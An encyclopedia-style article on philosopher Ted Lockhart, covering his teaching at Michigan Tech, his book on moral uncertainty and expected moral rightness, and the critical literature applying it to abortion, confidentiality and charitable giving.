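# Ted Lockhart: career and work on moral uncertainty

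## Education, teaching and the route to moral uncertainty

Ted W. Lockhart (born 1946) is an American philosopher who taught at Michigan Technological University in Houghton, Michigan. Philosophers know him mainly for his book *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* (2000), which asks what a person should do when she does not know which moral theory is right. Very roughly, he answers that she should judge each action by how right it is according to each theory, weighted by how likely she thinks that theory is to be true. An abstract of Andrew Sepielli's 2006 review describes the book as the first sustained discussion of the problem. Later writers tend to list Lockhart first among those who think that a moral claim can bear on a decision even if it may well be false. The subject has grown a good deal since, and in 2020 Lockhart's publisher, Oxford University Press, published MacAskill, Bykvist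 and Ord's *Moral Uncertainty*.

### Doubt about facts and doubt about morals

Moral uncertainty means being unsure what morality requires even when one knows the relevant non-moral facts. Suppose two guests are served stew. The first is convinced that eating beef is wrong but does not know whether the stew contains any. Her doubt is about a fact, and the cook can settle it by telling her. The second guest helped cut up the beef, so he knows what is in the stew, but he is unsure whether eating it would be wrong, and nothing the cook could tell him about the stew would resolve that.

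Moral doubt is common, and it often applies to only one of the options. In his review of Lockhart's *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Brian Weatherson (2002) remarks that people rarely have moral qualms about eating tofu curry or sending a cheque to Oxfam, but may have them about eating a sirloin steak, even if the philosopher Peter Singer's arguments against eating meat have not fully convinced them.

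Philosophers express such doubts as credences. A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, on a scale from 0 (certain it is false) to 1 (certain it is true). The second guest might have a credence of 0.3 that eating beef is wrong, and so 0.7 that it is permissible. These numbers measure only how likely he thinks each claim is, not how bad it would be to act on a mistake. To combine the two, he needs the idea of expected value.

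A medical case that the philosopher Frank Jackson published in 1991, and that the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* discusses, shows how expected value works when the doubt is about facts. Jill, a doctor, has three drugs for her patient John. Drug A will relieve his complaint without curing it. Of drugs B and C, one will cure him completely and the other will kill him, and Jill cannot tell which is which. Score a complete cure at 100, partial relief at 80 and death at 0 (these numbers are only for illustration). Drug B then has an expected value of 0.5 × 100 + 0.5 × 0 = 50, and so does drug C. Drug A has an expected value of 80. In general, one multiplies the value of each possible result of an action by its probability and adds up the products:

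EV(action) = p₁v₁ + p₂v₂ + … + pₙvₙ

So Jill should prescribe drug A. This is odd, because she knows that A is not the best drug for John. If she ranked the drugs by how likely each is to be the best, A would come last, with a probability of zero.

In one sense, Jill ought to prescribe the drug that will in fact cure John, since a fully informed doctor would. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy calls this the fact-relative or objective sense of "ought" and gives two reasons why it cannot be the only one that matters. It does not fit our practice of praise and blame, because we would blame Jill for gambling on drug B even if she got lucky. It also seems useless as advice, because Jill has no way of following it. Lockhart asks the same question about moral doubt, since "do whatever the true moral theory requires" is no more help to the guest with the stew than "prescribe the drug that cures"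 is to Jill.

Much of the later argument over Lockhart's book is about one difference between the two cases. Jill's three results all concern one patient's health, so they are easy to put on one scale. The guest has to compare how much is at stake under a theory on which eating beef is wrong with how much is at stake under one on which it is fine, and it is not obvious where he could get a scale that covers both.

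### Career at Michigan Tech

Michigan Tech lists "Dr. Ted W. Lockhart" among its former employees as a professor emeritus of humanities who retired in 2010. Neither that list nor his home page gives his degrees, the subject of any dissertation, the year he joined the university or the ranks he held before professor. Emeritus is an honorary rank, which Michigan Tech's current rule reserves for retired faculty who served full-time with distinction for at least ten years.

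His teaching is better documented. An online archive at Michigan Tech covers his courses from the winter of 1996–97 to the fall of 2008, and *Ted Lockhart's Home Page* lists the three he taught in the spring of 2009, the year before he retired.

The first was logic and critical thinking. Students learned the difference between deductive arguments, which are valid if the premises guarantee the conclusion, and inductive arguments, which can only make a conclusion likely. They practised showing that an argument is invalid by finding another argument of the same form with true premises and a false conclusion, then studied common fallacies.

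Lockhart's engineering ethics course started with moral theory. It covered consequentialism (the view that the rightness of an act depends on its results), Kant's theory of obligation, respect for persons, moral rights and virtue ethics, followed by individual and collective responsibility. He then turned to the profession's own rules. He compared the 1914 code of the American Society of Civil Engineers with contemporary codes, and covered the engineer and writer Samuel Florman's criticisms of the contemporary codes' first canon, which puts public safety and welfare above everything else. He also taught line-drawing, a method for judging a disputed case by whether it more closely resembles cases that are clearly right or cases that are clearly wrong. In 2008 the course included whistleblowing, conflicts of interest and risk assessment.

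The third course, biomedical ethics, opened with much the same theory, plus feminist moral theory and casuistry (reasoning from particular cases). The practical topics followed the American Medical Association's code: informed consent, decisions by surrogates, abortion and parental consent to it, the withdrawal of life-sustaining treatment, euthanasia and physician-assisted suicide.

Lockhart also taught outside ethics. The Michigan Tech archive lists philosophy of science for every fall that has an entry from 1998 to 2008, and Thomas Kuhn's account of scientific revolutions was a regular topic. Lockhart liked to use court cases about evolution. Early on he taught the Arkansas creation-science decision and the dispute between the philosophers Michael Ruse and Larry Laudan over whether the judge had reasoned well. By 2008 he was using testimony from the trial over intelligent design in Dover,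 Pennsylvania, instead.

These courses overlap to some extent with the book. In the winter of 1997–98, a little over two years before the book came out, Lockhart taught an ethics course that covered divine command theory, Mill's utilitarianism, Kant, W. D. Ross, moral rights, feminist theory and virtue ethics. A student who takes such a course seriously may well finish it with some credence in several theories and no rule for combining them. Ross is a suggestive case because he held that we have several basic duties which can conflict, and that our judgement about which one takes priority in a given situation is never more than probable opinion.

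Lockhart's teaching and his book share theories and problems, but it would be a guess to say that either led to the other. The book discusses abortion at length, and Lockhart was teaching biomedical ethics by the spring of 1997, but the archive does not give the topics for that term. Abortion first appears by name in the 2006 course outline. Medical confidentiality, another of the book's cases, is not a listed topic in any year, though confidentiality comes up in engineering ethics in 2005. The archive lists no course in decision theory. The closest match is a unit on Bayesian philosophy of science, which treats belief in a theory as a matter of degree. Lockhart taught it in 2005, five years after the book.

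The publisher's description of *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences* presents the problem more abstractly. According to this description, people often cannot avoid moral decisions, moral philosophers have not explained how they should decide when unsure, and Lockhart finds clues to an answer in decision theory, the study of rational choice under uncertainty. Lockhart may not have come to the subject in the order this argument follows.

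### Research ethics and publications

Late in his career, Lockhart joined a project on the responsible conduct of research, the ethical standards that scientists and engineers should follow. His colleague Michael Bowler led the project from 2008 to 2012. The US National Science Foundation provided $299,614 of its $344,683 in funding, and Michigan Tech provided the rest. The team drew on philosophy, cognitive and learning sciences, engineering, mathematics and technical communication, and studied science and engineering graduate students from several countries.

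The project set out to study how moral motivation relates to ethical sensitivity. Moral motivation includes the personal and professional values that move someone to act. Ethical sensitivity is the ability to notice what is ethically relevant in a situation, such as whose rights are involved or what an action will lead to. Both differ from moral uncertainty, the subject of Lockhart's book, in which a person recognizes a moral question but cannot answer it. A researcher who never notices that a colleague deserves credit for a result has not recognized the question, so she is not torn between moral theories.

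Lockhart co-authored three papers from this work, all with the same seven co-authors. In two of them, the team studied role orientation among researchers. They first developed a questionnaire to assess it, and a year later they asked whether it predicts ethical sensitivity. The last of the three papers appeared after Lockhart had retired.

His publications include:

- "Another Moral Standard", *Mind*, October 1977, pp. 582–586
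- *Moral Uncertainty and Its Consequences*, Oxford University Press, 2000
- "Testing for Ethical Sensitivity to Responsible Conduct of Research…", with Bowler and six others, June 2010
- "Assessing Role Orientation Among STEM Researchers", same authors, June 2010 (STEM stands for science, technology, engineering and mathematics)
- "Does a STEM Researcher's Role Orientation Predict His or Her Ethical Sensitivity…?", same authors, June 2011

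Lockhart wrote only the first two alone, twenty-three years apart. *Mind* published the five-page paper when he was about thirty, and Weatherson's review of the book in 2002.

### Moral uncertainty before 2000

Catholic theologians had argued since the sixteenth century over a version of Lockhart's question, namely what a person may do when it is doubtful whether a moral law forbids an action. In 1577 the Spanish Dominican Bartolomé de Medina answered that one may follow an opinion that permits the action if the opinion is "probable", even if the opposite opinion is more probable. This view became known as probabilism. "Probable" here meant roughly that good reasons or respected authorities supported the opinion, which is different from having a credence in it. The rival schools were stricter. Probabiliorists allowed the action only if the permissive opinion was the more probable one, and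 tutiorists required the safer course, the one that avoids any risk of sin. Blaise Pascal attacked probabilism in his *Provincial Letters* (1656–57) as a licence to seek out a lenient authority.

Most modern philosophers who wrote about moral uncertainty before Lockhart wrote one paper on it. In "Subjectivization in Ethics" (1989), James Hudson argued that a morally uncertain person cannot hedge, meaning that she cannot choose an option because it limits how wrong her action could turn out to be. He reasoned that two moral theories measure value in different units, and a person who is unsure between them has no way to convert one unit into the other.

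Suppose a guest deciding whether to eat a beef stew has a credence of 0.3 in a theory on which eating beef is wrong and 0.7 in a theory that permits it. The first theory scores eating at 0 and refusing at 10. The permissive theory scores eating at 2, because it pleases the cook, and refusing at 0. Weighted by his credences, eating comes to 0.3 × 0 + 0.7 × 2 = 1.4 and refusing to 0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × 0 = 3, so he should refuse. Multiplying the permissive theory's scores by ten changes neither its ranking of the options nor his credences, but eating now comes to 14 and refusing is still 3, so he should eat. Unless something fixes the size of each theory's units, the calculation can favour either option.

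Graham Oddie was more hopeful. In his chapter "Moral Uncertainty and Human Embryo Experimentation" (1994), he applied expected value to research on embryos, where people disagree about the embryo's moral status. *Practical Ethics Given Moral Uncertainty* cites the chapter alongside Lockhart's book.

Two years later Edward Gracely sided with Hudson. In "On the Noncomparability of Judgments Made by Different Ethical Theories" (1996) he argued that it is meaningless to compare how much importance different theories give an act. In his view, a person in doubt should follow the theory most likely to be right. For the guest with the stew, whose credence in the permissive theory is 0.7, that means eating the beef, however wrong it would be if the other theory were true.

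## The 2000 book: from the action most likely to be right to expected rightness

Lockhart asks what it is reasonable for people to do when they cannot be sure what they morally ought to do. His first answer is that they should choose the action they are most confident is morally permissible.

The guest has a credence of 0.3 that eating beef is wrong and is certain that refusing it is permissible. Eating the stew therefore has a 0.7 chance of being permissible and refusing it has a chance of 1, so Lockhart holds that he should refuse. Gracely would have him eat the stew, but Lockhart considers it decisive that the theory that permits eating beef also permits refusing it.

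The rule avoids Hudson's worry about converting units. For each option, the guest only has to add up his credences in the theories that permit it. He doesn't have to compare the stakes on one theory with the stakes on another.

The principle is also very demanding. If the guest were 99 per cent sure that eating beef is fine, he would still have to refuse, because he is certain that refusing is fine. Weatherson argues that, by the same reasoning, anyone who is certain that she may give a large sum to famine relief, but less than certain that she may keep it, must give it. He suggests that consequences this striking might be enough to refute the principle, though Lockhart disagrees.

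Another weakness is that the rule ignores how wrong an action might be. Sepielli (2016), in *Moral Uncertainty and Fetishistic Motivation*, defends the idea that moral uncertainty should affect our choices, but doubts that anything follows from the mere fact that an action might be wrong. We also need to know how wrong it might be and what reasons favor it.

### The three amendments

Lockhart amends his principle three times as he works through the book's practical cases. The first amendment is the most important. If moral rightness comes in degrees, a person should maximise the expected moral rightness of her action, not the probability that it is right:

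EMR(A) = c₁r₁(A) + c₂r₂(A) + … + cₙrₙ(A)

Here c₁ is her credence in the first moral theory, and r₁(A) is how right action A is under that theory, on a scale from 0 to 1. The other terms are defined the same way for the other theories. If rightness is always either 1 or 0, the sum is her total credence in the theories on which A is permissible. Lockhart's original rule is therefore the special case in which rightness does not come in degrees.

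A case from Makins (2025), in *Suppositional Desires and Rational Choice Under Moral Uncertainty*, shows the difference. A lottery winner wants to do the right thing by giving much of her prize away. She has a credence of 0.6 that she has special obligations to her close family, in which case it would be slightly better to make a few relatives financially secure. She has a credence of 0.4 in an impartial view, on which it would be much better to give the money to an effective malaria charity. On Lockhart's scale, the scores might look like this (they are only for illustration):

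| Option | Family view (credence 0.6) | Impartial view (credence 0.4) | Chance of being fully right | Expected moral rightness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A: give to family | 1 | 0 | 0.6 | 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0 = 0.60 |
| B: give to charity | 0.9 | 1 | 0.4 | 0.6 × 0.9 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.94 |

She should give the money to charity even though she thinks it more likely than not that she ought to give it to her family. Lockhart (2000) accepts results of this kind and holds that we should sometimes act against what we feel to be morally right.

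Her exact credences do not matter much here. If c is her credence in the family view, the expected rightness of giving to family is c, and that of giving to charity is 0.9c + (1 − c), or 1 − 0.1c. Giving to charity has the higher expected rightness as long as c is below about 0.91. Two people with credences of 0.3 and 0.8 could therefore disagree about family obligations and still agree on what to do with the money. This is roughly what Lockhart hopes for in applied ethics. As Weatherson describes it, he wants ethicists to be able to give good practical advice without first resolving disputes that look intractable. But someone with a credence of 0.95 should give to family, and the calculation assumes that the two views' scores belong on one scale, which Lockhart needs a further principle to justify.

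The second amendment is for people who cannot work out which action maximises expected rightness, perhaps because they are unsure of their own credences. They should choose the action that most probably maximises it or, more generally, the one with the highest *expected* expected rightness. These two rules can conflict. Suppose the lottery winner thinks there is a 0.7 chance that her credence in the family view is 0.95, and a 0.3 chance that it is 0.5. Giving to family then probably maximises expected rightness. But it scores only slightly higher than charity if her credence is 0.95 (0.95 against 0.905), and much lower if her credence is 0.5 (0.50 against 0.95). Averaged over both possibilities, family scores about 0.82 and charity about 0.92, so charity has the higher expected expected rightness.

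Weatherson has more doubts about this amendment than about the other two. He does not say why, but one reason might be that "most probably maximises" repeats the fault of Lockhart's original rule one level up, by ignoring how much one stands to lose. The version with expected expected rightness avoids this fault.

The third amendment is to judge whole courses of action instead of single acts. Suppose the prize arrives in ten yearly instalments. If the winner judges each instalment separately, she will give every one to charity, with an expected rightness of 0.94. But perhaps one instalment is enough to make her relatives secure, so that giving them one and charity nine scores 1 on the family view and 0.9 on the impartial view. This split has a higher expected rightness of 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96.

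### What kind of "should" is this?

Lockhart cannot be using "should" in its objective sense, because the action with the highest expected rightness may in fact be wrong. He calls his principle a norm of rational action, but Weatherson argues that in practice it is neither a norm of rational action nor a moral norm.

His argument rests on the case of Jane, who is on her way to visit a sick friend in hospital when a fellow subway rider convinces her that morality requires an impersonal concern for the whole world. She comes to believe she ought to find the patient most in need of a visitor and sit with that person instead. At the hospital, however, her new belief is weaker than her wish to see her friend, and she visits the friend, feeling a little guilty.

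Suppose the stranger was wrong and Jane did the right thing. She still violated Lockhart's principle, because she did not do what she thought most likely to be permissible. But it is hard to say what was wrong with her action. It was not immoral, because she did the right thing and did it out of care for her friend. Nor was it imprudent, because she did what she believed would best satisfy her desires. She may have lacked resolve, or she may have shown good sense in not dropping her friend because of one conversation. Weatherson concludes that her action is beyond criticism either way, so the principle should not guide action.

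It may not help to reply that Jane is hardly uncertain, since the stranger has convinced her. If Lockhart's principle fails for someone with a firm moral belief, it is not obvious why it should do better for someone who is less sure.

Lockhart replies instead that someone who acts rightly while believing she is acting wrongly is like a gambler who bets all his savings on a long shot and wins. The bet was foolish even though it paid off, and on this view Jane was merely lucky too.

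Weatherson thinks the comparison fails because Jane and the gambler want different things. The gambler wants to back the winner, whatever it turns out to be, and he is right to want that. Jane wants to see her friend. She may well have a duty to want to visit sick friends and help people in need, but she has no duty to want to do the right thing "whatever it turns out to be". Weatherson follows the philosopher Michael Smith in calling that general desire a moral fetish. Someone who has it may need to follow Lockhart's principle to get what she wants, but no standard requires anyone to have it.

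Makins reaches a related conclusion from decision theory, which usually concerns instrumental rationality, or how to achieve one's ends, whatever they are. Makins criticises a successor to Lockhart's rule, maximising expected choiceworthiness, where choiceworthiness is how strongly a moral theory favours an option. MacAskill and colleagues recommend this rule to morally conscientious people, who prefer doing right to doing wrong. Makins argues that they either require people to care only about morality, which instrumental rationality cannot require, or assume that people already do, which is unrealistic. Makins would replace each theory's score for an option with how much the person would desire that option if she supposed the theory to be true. The lottery winner's scores could then reflect her own comfort as well as her duties. A drawback is that a selfish person gets fairly selfish advice.

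This part of Weatherson's case has held up well. As a norm of rationality, Lockhart's principle seems to apply only to people who care enough about doing right. Lockhart could accept that and address the book to them, but he would still have to answer the charge that their motive is bad.

### Is moral hedging a fetish?

Weatherson developed the charge in a 2014 paper, "Running Risks Morally". Carla is baking a cake and thinks the powder in her hand is probably sweetener but may be arsenic. Martha would prefer steak to tofu, and thinks eating meat is probably permissible but may be seriously wrong. Weatherson agrees that Carla would do wrong by adding the powder, even if it turned out to be sweetener. But he sees nothing wrong with Martha ordering the steak if eating meat is in fact permissible. She does not value the cow's interests above her dinner, and in that case she does not have to.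 So if she turns the steak down, it can only be because she cares about morality as such.

Sepielli denies that Martha's motive has to be so abstract. If she has some credence that animal suffering matters, animal suffering itself can move her, though less strongly than if she were sure. He also argues that bad motives would not show that a rule is false.

Amelia Hicks concedes more to her opponents in *Moral Hedging and Responding to Reasons*. She starts from a theory of moral worth on which a person deserves credit for an action only if her motives match the reasons that justify it. On this theory, a hedger seems to show what Hicks calls zealotry, apathy, or both. Zealotry is being motivated by rightness itself, and apathy is being unmoved by what makes the action right.

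She replies that obstacles to doing right can create moral reasons of their own. If a corrupt representative blocks just laws, a voter has a reason to vote him out or, if she cannot, to pursue just laws by some other route. That second-best plan is a proper response to her situation, even though she would not need it in a better one. Moral uncertainty is also an obstacle, because it makes it hard to do the right thing except by accident. A person has a reason to resolve her uncertainty if she can, and otherwise to look for the best strategy available. When one option looks morally safe, that strategy will often be to hedge. A hedger who acts for this reason is responding to a genuine moral reason, so she is neither a zealot nor apathetic.

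Hicks adds that a person may hedge about meat because she cares about animals and does not know what she owes them. Even a plain wish to do the right thing need not be sinister. Hicks imagines Anthony, who wonders whether to set his cat on fire for fun, and Fatima, who is deciding whether to fail a student for plagiarism. Both say they just want to do the right thing. Anthony is horrifying because it seems anything could count as right for him. Fatima already knows some clear cases of right and wrong and is unsure about a hard one.

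This seems a good answer to the charge that hedging is always fetishistic. But it assumes that a person's own imperfections can give her moral reasons, a claim Hicks says she has not fully defended. The answer also changes Lockhart's position. In a later paper, *Non-Ideal Prescriptions for the Morally Uncertain*, Hicks asks what uncertain people *morally* should do, and notes that rational norms might give a different answer. If she is right, hedging may be sound moral advice for imperfect people whether or not rationality requires it. In *Rationality and Moral Risk*, Tarsney (2017) stays closer to Lockhart and offers a "moderate defense" of hedging as sometimes rational.

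### Blame and false moral views

In *The Irrelevance of Moral Uncertainty* (2015), Elizabeth Harman uses an argument about blame to oppose what she calls Uncertaintism, the view that a person's moral credences are crucial to how that person should act. Her main targets are writers who came after Lockhart, but she says her argument can be adapted to him.

In one example, Anne gives her dying husband what she has every reason to believe is the cure for his illness, but it is poison. She did what she should have done given her beliefs, so she is not to blame. Harman holds that, in general, a person is to blame for an action only if she should not have done it given her beliefs. If moral credences determine what a person should do, then someone who is certain of a false moral view should act on it, and so is blameless when she does.

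Harman thinks this is plainly false. In Harman's example, Max works for a Mafia family and sincerely believes that loyalty requires him to kill innocent people when the family's financial interests are at stake. He may have thought about morality as much as most people do and listened to the arguments against him. He knows that he is killing innocent people, and Harman thinks this is enough to make him blameworthy.

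In her second case, the person only partly believes a false view. Bob has promised to teach his daughter Sue to drive, as he taught her twin brother. He is 90 per cent sure that he ought to keep the promise, though breaking it would not be very seriously wrong. But after listening to a conservative speaker, he is now 10 per cent sure that teaching a woman to drive is gravely wrong.

On Lockhart's original rule, Bob should teach Sue, because teaching her has a 0.9 chance of being permissible. But under expected rightness, teaching scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0 = 0.9. If refusing is only slightly wrong on the view he grew up with, scoring 0.95, then refusing scores 0.9 × 0.95 + 0.1 × 1 = 0.955, and Bob should refuse. Harman finds this unacceptable because Bob would be treating his daughter badly for being female, and Sue could reasonably resent it.

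Harman's alternative, which she calls Actualism, is that what a person should do usually depends on her non-moral beliefs and what morality actually requires. This explains why caution often looks right. A police officer at a shooting range should not fire if there is a 10 per cent chance that a cleaner is behind the targets, because of the risk of killing someone, whatever the officer thinks about the morality of killing. Similarly, a slaveholder with a slight doubt about beating his slaves should stop because he knows that he is beating captive people, not because of his moral doubt.

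Defenders of Uncertaintism might say that they mean a different "should", one that depends only on a person's moral beliefs. Harman allows that there is such a "should" but thinks it is uninteresting. Suppose Nora knows that scientists agree the earth is more than 6,000 years old, and that Tom says it is not. If we ignored everything except Tom's opinion, we could say that Nora should believe him, but nobody would care about that sense of "should".

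Sepielli (2017), in *How Moral Uncertaintism Can Be Both True and Interesting*, answers the case of Bob by changing which probabilities count. He uses epistemic probabilities, the kind people express when they say "there is a slight chance that this is wrong". These can differ from the credences of the person acting. Bob's credence in the conservative view is 0.1, but Sepielli puts its epistemic probability at about zero, because he thinks morality is about such things as pleasure, pain and autonomy and not about anyone's "proper role". On his view, Bob should therefore teach Sue to drive.

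This does little to help Lockhart, whose principle depends on the person's own confidence. It would not help Bob much either, because he would still think the conservative view has a one in ten chance of being right.

Sepielli's answer to the charge of being uninteresting is more useful to Lockhart. He agrees that it is pointless to ask what Nora should believe on Tom's word alone. But a person who wants to do what she has most reason to do, without knowing what that is, can at least try her best, and this requires considering how likely the various moral views are. "Do what morality actually requires" cannot describe her best try, because she would still not know what to do.

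Sepielli then separates two kinds of rightness. An action is first-order right if the true moral theory recommends it given the non-moral probabilities, which is close to Harman's view. It is second-order right if the probabilities of the moral theories support it. Sepielli does not think that the two combine into an overall verdict, or that anyone needs one. A person who is certain of a moral theory follows it, and a person who is uncertain can be guided only by second-order rightness. So he can say that a bad moral view does not become good because someone believes it, and also that something is wrong with a person who settles on an action as right and then fails to do it.

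This account may face a regress, because people can also be unsure how to handle moral uncertainty. Someone might wonder whether to hedge or to follow the most probable theory, and then wonder how to deal with that doubt. Sepielli replies that the levels often converge. He is far more confident in hedging than in following the most probable theory, so at the next level up both approaches are likely to tell him to hedge. He admits that convergence is harder with more theories and options.

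Neither side has persuaded the other. Hedden (2016), in *Does mite make right?*, argued that the search for a theory like Lockhart's is doomed, partly because moral facts, unlike many ordinary facts, are always accessible in principle. In 2025 Makins still counted Harman's position among the prominent views, but objected that it ignores how much is at stake on each theory. Sepielli considers his remaining disagreement with Harman fairly narrow. Both accept that there is a sense of "should" that depends only on how probable various moral claims are, but they disagree about whether that sense matters.

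## Abortion, medical confidentiality and giving to the poor

Most of Lockhart's book consists of case studies in which he applies and amends his principle. He discusses abortion at length, as well as patient confidentiality, the US Supreme Court's abortion decision in *Roe v. Wade* and, briefly, charitable giving.

### The argument about abortion

Lockhart's argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A woman who is unsure what is permissible should choose the option she is most confident is permissible.
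2. In ordinary cases, she can be almost certain that not having an abortion is permissible.
3. She cannot be as certain that having one is permissible, if she gives any real credence to the arguments against it.
4. So she should not have the abortion.

Suppose a pregnant woman is 95 per cent sure that an abortion would be permissible and 99 per cent sure that continuing the pregnancy would be. Under Lockhart's rule, she should continue the pregnancy. This holds even if she has studied the arguments against abortion and rejected them all, because a few per cent of remaining doubt is enough to make abortion the less certain option.

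The argument depends heavily on its second premise. Many people think abortion is usually wrong, but hardly anyone thinks it is usually required. Dan Moller (2011) points out in *Abortion and Moral Risk* that if it were, giving birth would generally be wrong.

MacAskill and colleagues quote Lockhart's conclusion that, in the vast majority of situations, "not having an abortion is the reasonable choice of action". Weatherson suggests that extreme fetal deformity may be an exception, since a woman might then doubt that continuing the pregnancy is permissible. Pope John Paul II took a stricter view in a 1995 encyclical, writing that the mere probability that a human person is involved justifies an absolute prohibition. This is close to the old tutiorist rule of always taking the safer course. Lockhart compares only how likely each option is to be permissible, so his answer can change with the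 case.

The argument leaves out the burden of the pregnancy on the woman. Moller traces the omission to Lockhart's assumption that moral norms are the only ones that matter. A woman in this position typically thinks abortion is probably fine and has strong personal reasons for having one. If she is told that she has most *moral* reason to decline, she can reply that those reasons seem weak and her other reasons are much stronger. MacAskill and colleagues similarly count every reason a person has, so in their view an option is rarely better just because it is morally safe.

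This is a good objection to Lockhart's claim that declining is the reasonable choice. Moral risk could still matter even if the objection succeeds, and Moller thinks it matters quite a lot.

### Moller's more modest version

Moller's starting point is that people easily go wrong in moral reasoning. His example is an argument he takes from the philosopher Don Marquis. On this argument, killing someone is normally wrong because it deprives the victim of a valuable future, and abortion is deeply wrong too because it deprives the fetus of a comparable future.

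One could resist this by denying that the fetus is the same individual as the later child, since no memories or intentions connect them. But if people are fundamentally living organisms, as some philosophers hold, the two probably are the same. One could also appeal to Judith Jarvis Thomson's story, in which a person kidnapped to keep a dying violinist alive seems entitled to disconnect him. Moller replies that our intuitions about helping strangers are unstable. Most people think that if you met a stranger bleeding to death in the middle of nowhere, you would have to let him ruin your carpet to stop the bleeding, even if you had spent your life savings on it. Moller argues that nobody should be very confident about either question.

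He then argues that a chance of error can matter even to someone who thinks an act is probably fine. In one example, Frank, the dean of a medical school, can pursue research by plan A or plan B. All ten members of his ethics committee are sure plan B is permissible, but four think plan A would be a moral catastrophe. Frank picks plan A because it involves slightly less paperwork. Frank seems to have done something wrong, even though most of his advisers think both plans are fine.

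Frank could have avoided the risk with almost no sacrifice, which a pregnant woman usually can't do. So Moller weighs how likely the act is to be wrong, how wrong it would be, how much sacrifice avoiding it would require, how far the person is responsible for facing the choice, and whether the alternative also carries moral risks. He concludes that most women have a moral reason to avoid abortion, "probably not a weak one", but that other considerations can override it.

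Moller's view is easier to defend than Lockhart's conclusion, but less useful as advice, because he does not say how to weigh the factors against each other. A woman who accepts everything he says may still not know what to do.

### Confidentiality and *Roe v. Wade*

Lockhart had published on two of his other cases before the book. PhilArchive, an online philosophy archive, lists his "A Decision-Theoretic Reconstruction of Roe v. Wade" (1991) and "Professions, Confidentiality, and Moral Uncertainty" (1992). Weatherson mentions both cases but doesn't give Lockhart's verdict on either. Still, it is fairly clear from the principle what the people deciding would have to weigh.

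In a confidentiality case, a professional has to choose between keeping a patient's secret and revealing it to protect someone. In the best-known example, Prosenjit Poddar, a Berkeley student, told a university psychologist in 1969 that he would kill Tatiana Tarasoff. The campus police held him briefly and let him go, and he killed her. Her family sued the University of California and won on the claim that it had failed in a duty to protect her.

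In a confidentiality case, both silence and a warning might be wrong, so it matters how wrong each might be. Suppose a psychologist has a credence of 0.6 that her promise of confidentiality binds her even when a patient makes a threat, and 0.4 that she must protect the person in danger. As an illustration, say that on the first view silence has a moral rightness of 1 and a warning 0.7, because a warning breaks a promise but may save a life. On the second view, a warning has a rightness of 1 and silence 0. The expected moral rightness of a warning is then 0.6 × 0.7 + 0.4 × 1 = 0.82, against 0.6 for silence, so she should give the warning even though silence is more likely to be permissible.

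Her uncertainty about the facts also matters. If the patient is almost certainly only venting, silence might score 0.9 on the second view. Its expected rightness then rises to 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 0.9 = 0.96, and she should keep the secret.

In *Roe v. Wade* (1973), the Supreme Court had to decide whether states could prohibit abortion. It recognised a constitutional right to abortion, which lasted until the Court overturned the decision in June 2022 (The Hastings Center, *Abortion*). The majority in *Roe* declined to settle when life begins, noting that doctors, philosophers and theologians had reached no consensus.

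Even if a woman who is unsure whether abortion is permissible should decline one, it may not follow that judges with the same doubts should let the states ban it. Moller warns against a similar inference about legislators. A woman who declines an abortion to avoid a moral risk bears much of the burden herself, but a legislator who votes for a ban mostly imposes it on other people. If abortion is permissible, the ban seriously harms many women for nothing, which would itself be deeply wrong. Banning abortion and allowing it therefore both carry a grave moral risk. A judge could consistently think that most women should avoid abortion and still refuse to allow a ban.

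Ziegler (2018) argues that American abortion law mixes moral uncertainty with "objective" uncertainty, and that judges should handle the objective kind by looking for evidence of a law's purpose and effect. Another problem is that citizens disagree, so a judge's credences may differ widely from those of the people who have to live with the ruling. In *Moral Uncertainty and Public Justification*, Barrett and Schmidt combine theories of moral uncertainty with the view that the state may act only in ways it can justify to all reasonable people. Lockhart's principle starts from one person's credences and does not include that requirement.

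### Charitable giving

According to Weatherson, Lockhart denies in the book that his principle requires almost everyone to give large sums to famine relief, because its recommendation depends on what else a person believes. Some people think it fairly probable that large gifts would be very wrong, because they believe we have strong obligations to ourselves and to those closest to us. The principle does not recommend that they give.

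Whether this answer works depends on two credences. Let s be a person's credence that she must make a large gift, and f her credence that making it would wrong her family or herself. Suppose she thinks both options are otherwise permissible. Giving then has a probability of 1 − f of being permissible, and keeping the money has a probability of 1 − s. So she should give only if s is greater than f. If s is 0.10 and f is 0.15, she should keep her money.

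If rightness comes in degrees, f has to be larger, or the wrong to her family more serious, for keeping the money to be the better choice. Suppose keeping the money scores 0 on the demanding view, but giving it away scores 0.5 on the family view because it is a lesser wrong. Keeping the money then has an expected rightness of 0.90 and giving it away has 1 − 0.15 × 0.5 = 0.925, so she should give it away after all.

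Lockhart's answer is valid, but it may not help many people. It helps a parent whose gift would use up a child's college fund much more than it helps Alice, MacAskill and colleagues' example of someone who can spend £20 on a restaurant meal or on four bed nets that would protect eight children from malaria for two years. It is hard to see whom she would wrong by buying the nets. MacAskill and colleagues think morally uncertain people should give their family and friends some extra weight. But they also argue that anyone with even moderate credence in Singer's view that failing to donate is as wrong as letting a child drown in front of you should give away a substantial share of her resources.

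### Advice without agreement

Lockhart writes that if his argument about abortion is sound, much of what philosophers say about its morality is unnecessary for practical purposes. An applied ethicist could then give good advice to a woman with moral doubts about abortion without first working out whether a fetus has a right to life. MacAskill and colleagues compare this kind of argument to the philosopher's stone.

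Others have applied similar reasoning to criminal justice and bioethics. Sepielli, in *Decision-Making under Moral Uncertainty*, mentions the suggestion that we should radically change criminal justice if there is any reason to suspect that retributivism, the view that wrongdoers deserve punishment, is mistaken. Napier, in *Uncertain Bioethics*, argues for caution about harming or killing human beings when the beliefs used to justify it are insecure, and applies this to abortion, stem cell research and euthanasia. Moller would be less hopeful about applying such reasoning to euthanasia, because letting an infant suffer horribly when it will soon die anyway is also morally risky.

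Weatherson extends the principle to eating meat, which Lockhart does not discuss. If the principle is true, anyone with slight moral doubts about eating meat must give it up. Weatherson worries that such striking results might refute the principle. The argument would be a modus tollens, which rejects a claim because something false follows from it: people with slight doubts need not give up meat, so the principle is false.

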